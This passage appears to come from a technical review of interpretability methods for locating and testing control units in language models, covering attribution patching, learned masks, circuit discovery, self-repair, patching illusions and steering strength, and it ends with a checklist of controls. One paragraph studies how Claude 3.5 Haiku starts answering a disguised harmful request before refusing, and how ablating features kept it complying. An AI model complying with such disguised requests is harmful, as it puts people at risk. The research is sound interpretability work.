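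*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a method that patches a small sample of units and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. On a single prompt, the method adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every untested unit. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test more of the top-ranked units. However, it leaves the untested units in the same order, so it can't move a gate that attribution patching has underestimated above other untested units. Across many prompts, the method learns a separate correction for each unit, which could change that order. On factual questions, these separate corrections cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

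### Learning which units to change together

Testing or scoring units one at a time can miss a set that works only in combination. A learned mask searches for the set directly. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021), the intervention is

$$\hat h = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where $h$ holds the units' activations, $m$ is 1 for the units to change and 0 for the rest, and $b$ holds their new values. Training adjusts both $m$ and $b$ to reverse the model's choice between two words, with a limit on how many entries of $m$ can be nonzero. Another term penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

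Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between exactly 0 and 1, so the search replaces each entry with a random variable that can vary smoothly. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{u}{1-u} + \ln\alpha\Big)\right), \qquad m = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, training adjusts $\alpha$, and the other letters are constants. The second formula stretches $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clips the result back to that range. With $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, any $s$ below 0.083 gives a mask of exactly 0, and any above 0.917 gives exactly 1.

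De Cao and colleagues applied this method to the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found two number units. Changing an average of 3.3 of its 1,300 units at every word reversed the verb's number 99.3% of the time. Units 79, 498 and 776 appeared in all 25 runs of the search. Unit 988 appeared in 44% and unit 630 in 56%, which suggests that the two are interchangeable. Learning a mask therefore finds one sufficient set of units, and another run may find a different set.

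Unit 1150, which seems to control when the number units update, was not among the six units selected. The search optimised for reversing the verb's number, and forcing a unit that only opens and closes other units' gates would not specify singular or plural. A joint search is more likely to find gates if it optimises for the process they control. For example, Zou and colleagues found their 32 gate heads by optimising for whether the model reported a change at all.

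### Automated circuit discovery

Circuit discovery searches for connections as well as units. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes the standard procedure, ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it patches the signal one component sends to another and removes the connection if the output barely changes. ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection, so researchers often score all connections by attribution patching instead and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces the behaviour.

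If the search treats a head's query, key and value as separate inputs, it can show that an upstream unit changes where the head attends. But the order of removal can hide redundant units. If two suppressors form an OR gate, the search discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become necessary. The finished circuit then appears to have only one suppressor. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines noising and denoising to recover AND, OR and additive arrangements.

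### Negative edges in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs can show directly that one feature inhibits another. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the linear routes between them. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so a negative edge means that the source pushes the target's activity down.

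A graph that includes only active features can miss strong inhibition. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +6 from features for conversations and −8 from "known answer" features. Its total input is −2, so it is inactive, and a graph made with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* would omit both the feature and the −8 edge. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two prompts and including features that are active on at least one of them. They also suggest looking for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation.

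The graphs don't show inhibition that works through attention, because they hold attention patterns fixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku begins to answer a disguised harmful request and then refuses. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention fixed, the model still refused, but in different words. When they let attention change too, the model kept complying, so the graph had left out the most important route.

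The influence a graph predicted one feature would have on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Small sets that force an output

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, search Gemma 2 2B for the fewest units that keep its next token the same when the prompt changes. They call them neurons, but they are features of the network that stands in for the model in an attribution graph. The search has four steps:

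1. Make variations of the prompt by deleting or replacing words, and record each unit's activation and its contribution to the output.
2. Rank the units by average contribution.
3. Go down the list, fixing each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, and keep it only if the original token then survives more of the variations. Stop when it survives at least 90%.
4. Remove any unit that the set doesn't need to stay above 90%.

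Yu and colleagues tested this on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and factual statements (CounterFact), and compared it with fixing the three, five or ten units with the highest contributions.

| Units fixed | Output unchanged, SST-2 | Output unchanged, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Top 5 | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| Top 10 | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| WASD (average of 1.53 units on SST-2, 2.82 on CounterFact) | 91.9% | 92.6% |

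The comparison units also had values tuned for the best result, so extreme values alone don't explain the difference. But WASD searches until it reaches 90%, which nearly guarantees a high score. The comparison still shows that a unit can contribute a lot without being sufficient.

In another experiment, the researchers identified units that kept the output in Chinese on a few Chinese prompts, then held those units at fixed values while the model completed English prompts. The model answered in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% with instructions in the prompt and 14.8% with the five highest-contributing units. These are control units in the sense used here, but the test doesn't show that they normally determine the language, because the fixed values were far above the recorded ones. The search would also discard a gate that has no effect until another unit is on, because it adds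 units one at a time.

### Neurons that help or hinder a task

Most searches are for units that support a behaviour. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also looked for neurons that hinder it. They used multiple-choice questions on four tasks, from naming parts of a sentence to common-sense reasoning, and shuffled the options three ways to reduce the effect of lucky guesses.

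For each neuron, they averaged the gradient of the correct option's probability at 16 points between zero and the neuron's actual value, then multiplied the average by that value to get a score. Positive scores mark helpful neurons and negative scores mark hindering ones. They used five questions per task for the search, discarded neurons whose sign changed between questions, and kept the 100 neurons with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest. They then silenced or doubled 100 neurons at a time and tested the model on 100 other questions. They silenced helpful neurons and doubled hindering ones to lower accuracy, and did the opposite to raise it. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy.

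| Model | Aim | Helpful only | Hindering only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Lower accuracy | 42.1% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Raise accuracy | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Lower accuracy | 46.0% | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Raise accuracy | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Lower accuracy | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Raise accuracy | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% |

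Changing random neurons had almost no effect, so the scores do find influential ones. It is less clear that mixing the two kinds helps. Li and colleagues reported the best of 11 mixtures, and because the 11 included using only one kind, the best could hardly do worse than that. The drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 7B fell from about 54% to about 26%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Changing 100 neurons shared by several tasks lowered its accuracy by 38.5% on average, so some of these neurons may support answering multiple-choice questions in general.

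The same neuron can help with one task and hurt another, so a negative score isn't enough to identify a neuron as a suppressor or a gate. A neuron that simply promotes a wrong option would also get a negative score.

### Choosing and combining screens

The ratings below follow from how each screen works, not from a benchmark.

| Screen | Scales all logits | Suppresses words | Switches heads | Default-response gate | Trigger |
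|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | good | good | good | partial | poor |
| Direct logit attribution | poor | good | poor | only if it writes the default | poor |
| Paired activations | partial | partial | partial | good | good |
| Attribution patching | good, if $Y$ is entropy | good | poor if attention is saturated | partial | partial |
| Learned mask | depends on objective | good | good | good | good, if trained on the process it starts |
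| Circuit discovery | partial | good | good, if queries are separate | misses redundant gates | partial |
| Attribution graph | poor | good | poor | good with paired prompts | partial |

It makes sense to combine two screens that fail for different reasons. For a suspected trigger, the two screens could be paired activations, which don't depend on gradients, and attribution patching with path averaging, which filters out units that respond to the prompt but don't affect the answer. For a confidence gate, they could be a weight-based screen and attribution patching with entropy as the output measure. Researchers should test every unit that ranks high on either list, because keeping only units that rank high on both would discard those that one screen misses.

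The next step is to patch each candidate in both directions, on prompts that weren't used in the search, and compare it with random units of the same type. New prompts are essential because candidates at the top of a long list are there partly by luck. If 10,000 units have no effect and each measurement has a random error of 0.1 logits, the largest measured effect will typically be nearly 0.4 logits. Even a unit with a high gradient score may not control the behaviour when it alone is changed. For candidates that pass, the four-run interaction test can help separate gates from units that only add or subtract.

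Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the rejected units together to estimate what the screens have missed. If patching the groups has little effect, the screens are unlikely to have missed a unit with a large effect, although opposing effects within a group can cancel out.

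## When ablation, patching and steering mislead

Interventions give the best evidence about a unit, but they can make it seem less or more important than it is. Ablating an important unit may change the output little because later components compensate for the loss. Steering an unimportant unit strongly enough can also change the output dramatically.

### Later components that compensate

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case of self-repair in the name task. When they ablated GPT-2 small's name-mover heads, other heads began to copy the correct name. They suspected that dropout during training had produced these backup heads.

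Self-repair does not require dropout, since McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts to get the total effect. The total should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also disrupts whatever later layers build on the missing output, but in most layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

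Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. If $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit was higher than before the ablation. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to ablation scores.

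Some of the repair needs no response from any later component. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, $S'$ instead of $S$, and enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no later heads or neurons to influence, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

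If the correct logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor produces nearly all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where each head mattered most, normalisation made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values to calculate this figure and treat it as a rough guide.

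The type of ablation also affects the divisor. For one head in Pythia 160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even where the head had contributed positively to it.

Later components supply much of the remaining repair, often by subtracting less. Suppose head P adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating P also stops N, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced P's contribution. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensate on different prompts. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in whole feed-forward layers, which accounted for almost all the compensation when the researchers ablated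 attention layer 23 of 32.

GPT-2 small's negative heads, which suppress words that earlier heads have copied, also behave like N. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads, by contrast, had little negative effect in the intact model and began to support the correct name only after the ablation.

Recent work suggests that much apparent repair after ablation is opposition that was already present. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured how a direction's total effect changes with the size of the change to another component. On the name task, all seven heads that followed its proposed rule were counterweights, meaning they already opposed the signal in the intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers write partly opposite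 vectors on ordinary text in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so ablating the earlier layer probably removes some of the correction as well. This pattern can't explain self-repair in GPT-2, which doesn't show it.

Researchers can tell a counterweight from a backup by comparing the later unit's contribution before and after the ablation. A change from −0.7 to 0 means that the unit is a counterweight that has stopped opposing the signal, while a change from 0 to +0.7 means that it is a backup that has started to supply the signal. Either change makes the ablated unit look less important.

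Researchers can address these problems by reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect, repeating the ablation with the final divisor frozen, and using path patching to hold later components at their original values. To find backups, they can ablate the main units first and then check which other units have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this with the three name movers in GPT-2 small. Its score for identifying eight known backup heads rose from 0.60 with single ablations to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The method requires already knowing which units to remove first.

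Self-repair also limits what a null result can show. It is one possible reason removing Phi-4-mini's candidate gate had almost no effect on its refusals.

### Neurons whose signal hardly changes

A large ablation effect can also mislead. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not change the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested on smaller models how much we can conclude from this kind of result.

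The first used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the gap between the correct and incorrect options' logits, and then tried other replacement values:

| Neurons changed | Value written in | Median change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected | Zero | −27% |
| 12 random | Zero | 0% |
| 12 selected | Average over other capital questions | 0% |
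| 12 selected | Value from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| 12 selected | Value from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

These neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about the particular question. The typical deviation from a neuron's average activation was 0.12, while the typical size of an activation was 2.53. The neurons still look like an important mechanism by the usual standards, because they have a much larger effect than random neurons, their individual effects add up almost perfectly, and zeroing them lowered the gap by 24% on ten new questions.

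That doesn't rule out a gate that stays open for every two-option question, since only zeroing would close it. Researchers could test for such a gate by patching in values from a different kind of prompt, such as ordinary prose, and checking whether the gap shrinks. If it does, the neurons respond to the task even though they carry no information about the answer.

### Several sets that flip the same answer

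Yavuz's second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer "Simba", or the equivalent intermediate answer, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

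Twelve neurons have only $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons flipped the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed, across those questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Fewest needed for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping sets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

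A group of units that changes an answer is often larger than it needs to be, and it may contain two separate groups, either of which would change the answer on its own.

Whether a set looks unique also depends on how confident the model was initially. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the gap between the two answers by 0.5. If the gap is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and two separate sets of five fit into the 12. If the gap is 3, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The second case looks like a more unified mechanism, though the neurons do the same thing in both. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Of the 15 flipped questions with a gap below 4 logits, 13 had non-overlapping sets, compared with only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

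Unlike the neurons in the capital-city experiment, these respond to the content of the question, but less specifically than the flips suggest. Copying in their values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the gap by 85% to 92% of its original size, while values from the matching simpler question lowered it by 152% to 189%. Roughly half of the effect therefore seems to come from disrupting the original answer, whatever replaces it.

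Yavuz recommends reporting this kind of control along with the sizes of the sufficient sets and the original gap. The results come from at most 11 questions per model. The search for alternatives covered only the 12 selected neurons, so other sufficient sets may exist outside them.

### Directions that work only when patched

Researchers often patch a single direction within a component instead of the whole component. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

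$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that returns its own input $x$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, although $h_1$ varies with the input. By contrast, $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every input. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$:

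| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Halfway between $h_1$ and $-h_2$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| All of $h$ | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ works as well as patching $h_3$. The patch projects the difference of 4 in $h_1$ onto this direction, which adds 2 to $h_1$ and 2 to $h_2$. This activates a dormant pathway by setting $h_2$ to 2, a value no input could produce.

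Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the feed-forward neurons in layer 8, which contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream just after that layer. The percentages are how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

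| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random ones.

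Several of the researchers who developed DAS disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) pointed out that removing the ignored part also damages $h_3$, the direction that everyone accepts in the toy network, reducing the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the output returns to 5 if we rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires. The same is true of the diagonal direction, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The toy example shows that a patch can use a dormant pathway, but the evidence that this happened in GPT-2 comes mainly from patching the whole layer.

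Wu and colleagues also argued that the feed-forward result was too weak to mislead anyone, since the patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of nearly half the logit difference large for one component, because several components normally contribute to it. Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is to a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Neither group thinks the feed-forward layer holds much information about the names' positions, but they disagree about whether DAS went wrong there or simply returned a weak result.

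In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general check, comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same site. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network this holds exactly. The two diagonals change the output by +4 and −4, and $h_3$ changes it by +4, for a total of +4. Patching only the first diagonal and $h_3$ would give +8, twice the effect of the whole state. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the output back, so a larger effect does not mean that the part isolates the signal better.

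Training can select a part of a state that has a larger effect when patched alone than the whole state does. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) in the last state before the output had three times the effect of copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the whole-state effect instead of producing the largest effect possible. This removed most of the excess across 14 models.

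A whole-state patch is a useful but imperfect reference because it also copies unrelated differences between the prompts, which might cancel a real signal. If patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the next step is to patch the rest of the state and find what opposes that direction.

### How hard to push

Steering adds a further choice, the strength of the push. Che and Li's tests of entity features at natural values showed how much this can matter. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu proposed a way to compare strengths across neurons and models. Let $g$ be the length of the push divided by the length of the residual stream. If the push is at right angles to the stream, the cosine between the new stream and the neuron's output direction is

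$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

This angle determines what later components read after normalisation. As with entropy neurons, the original content shrinks, here to $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$ of its former size:

| Size of the push, $g$ | Cosine with the neuron's direction | Original content that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | 54% |

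The formula matched measured cosines to two decimal places in six model architectures. It also implies that a push with $g = 1$ weakens everything else in the stream by 29%, whatever the push's direction represents, so strong steering needs a control with random directions.

Liu found neurons that switch a behaviour only within a certain range of strengths. One is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On simple sums, the model adds until the cosine reaches about 0.3, then starts to multiply instead. Its output begins to break down at about 0.75 and collapses fully near 0.84. The useful range of $g$ therefore runs from about 0.3 to somewhat over 1, which includes both worked values, 0.5 and 1.

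Pushing another neuron, number 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, switches English output to Chinese. It has no effect below a cosine of about 0.18, and from 0.30 to 0.70 the output switches at the first token. Near the point of collapse, the model still writes in Chinese but repeats itself. Liu also pushed ten random neurons of comparable strength in each layer, and none produced the switch.

A researcher who tried only one strength could conclude that either of these neurons does nothing, controls the behaviour, or just breaks the model. The safe range also differs between models. When random neurons were pushed, text collapsed at an average $g$ of 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B, but at 1.4 to 1.8 in seven other models. A push of 0.5, which switches Llama's arithmetic, would therefore usually make Gemma's text collapse.

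The length of the output matters too. The arithmetic neuron never produced a product within the first six tokens at any strength, but the switch appeared by the eighth, so a test of the next-token logits would have missed it. At a cosine of 0.20, the language neuron took 96 tokens to act. A long output can also mislead, because the model kept writing in Chinese after the push had stopped. Liu traced this to the text already in the response. With no push, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when the response began in Chinese.

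Ranking neurons by gradient missed both controllers. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent, although it switched the language on all 12 prompts. The arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61. Liu argues that these neurons write in directions that hardly affect the output until a larger push makes later layers respond. A second-order score ranked the arithmetic neuron first in the same pool, but when Liu used it to search 200 neurons, it selected ones that had no effect. Comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then steering the candidates worked better.

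The low gradient scores may still be accurate for ordinary text. Without steering, the cosine between the stream and the output direction of most such neurons is close to zero, far below the value at which the behaviour switches. The experiments show that these two neurons can control language and arithmetic, but not that the model normally uses them to do so. Copying the language neuron's natural values between English and Chinese prompts would test this more directly.

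Liu also tried to predict which neurons could change a behaviour before the text collapsed. The predictions were right for 11 of 15 neurons not used to develop the method, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10. The method predicted the point of collapse somewhat better, with an average error of 0.14 in the cosine. It cannot yet calculate when a behaviour will switch from the weights alone, so researchers still have to test a range of strengths.

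### A checklist of controls

Few studies will need every control below. The right controls depend on the claim, because a null ablation result and a successful steering experiment can mislead for different reasons.

| Before concluding that… | Run this control | Be suspicious if… |
|---|---|---|
| a unit doesn't matter | Measure its direct effect, freeze the final divisor, and ablate likely backups as well | the direct effect is much larger than the total, or the unit matters more once the others are gone |
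| a unit has a special role | Make changes of the same size to many random units of the same type and layer | the random units have similar effects |
| a unit carries particular information | Copy in its values from other prompts of the same kind | only zeroing has an effect |
| a constant signal is not a gate | Copy in its values from a different kind of prompt | these values change the behaviour |
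| a set of units is the mechanism | Test smaller subsets, then search again without the units already found | another set works just as well |
| a learned direction is one the model uses | Test it on new prompts and compare it with a patch of the whole component | the direction does more than the whole |
| a unit normally controls a behaviour | Copy its natural values between prompts, in both directions | only values outside the natural range work |
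| steering has no effect, or only does damage | Try strengths from the natural range up to collapse, and read enough of the output | the result comes from one strength or one token |
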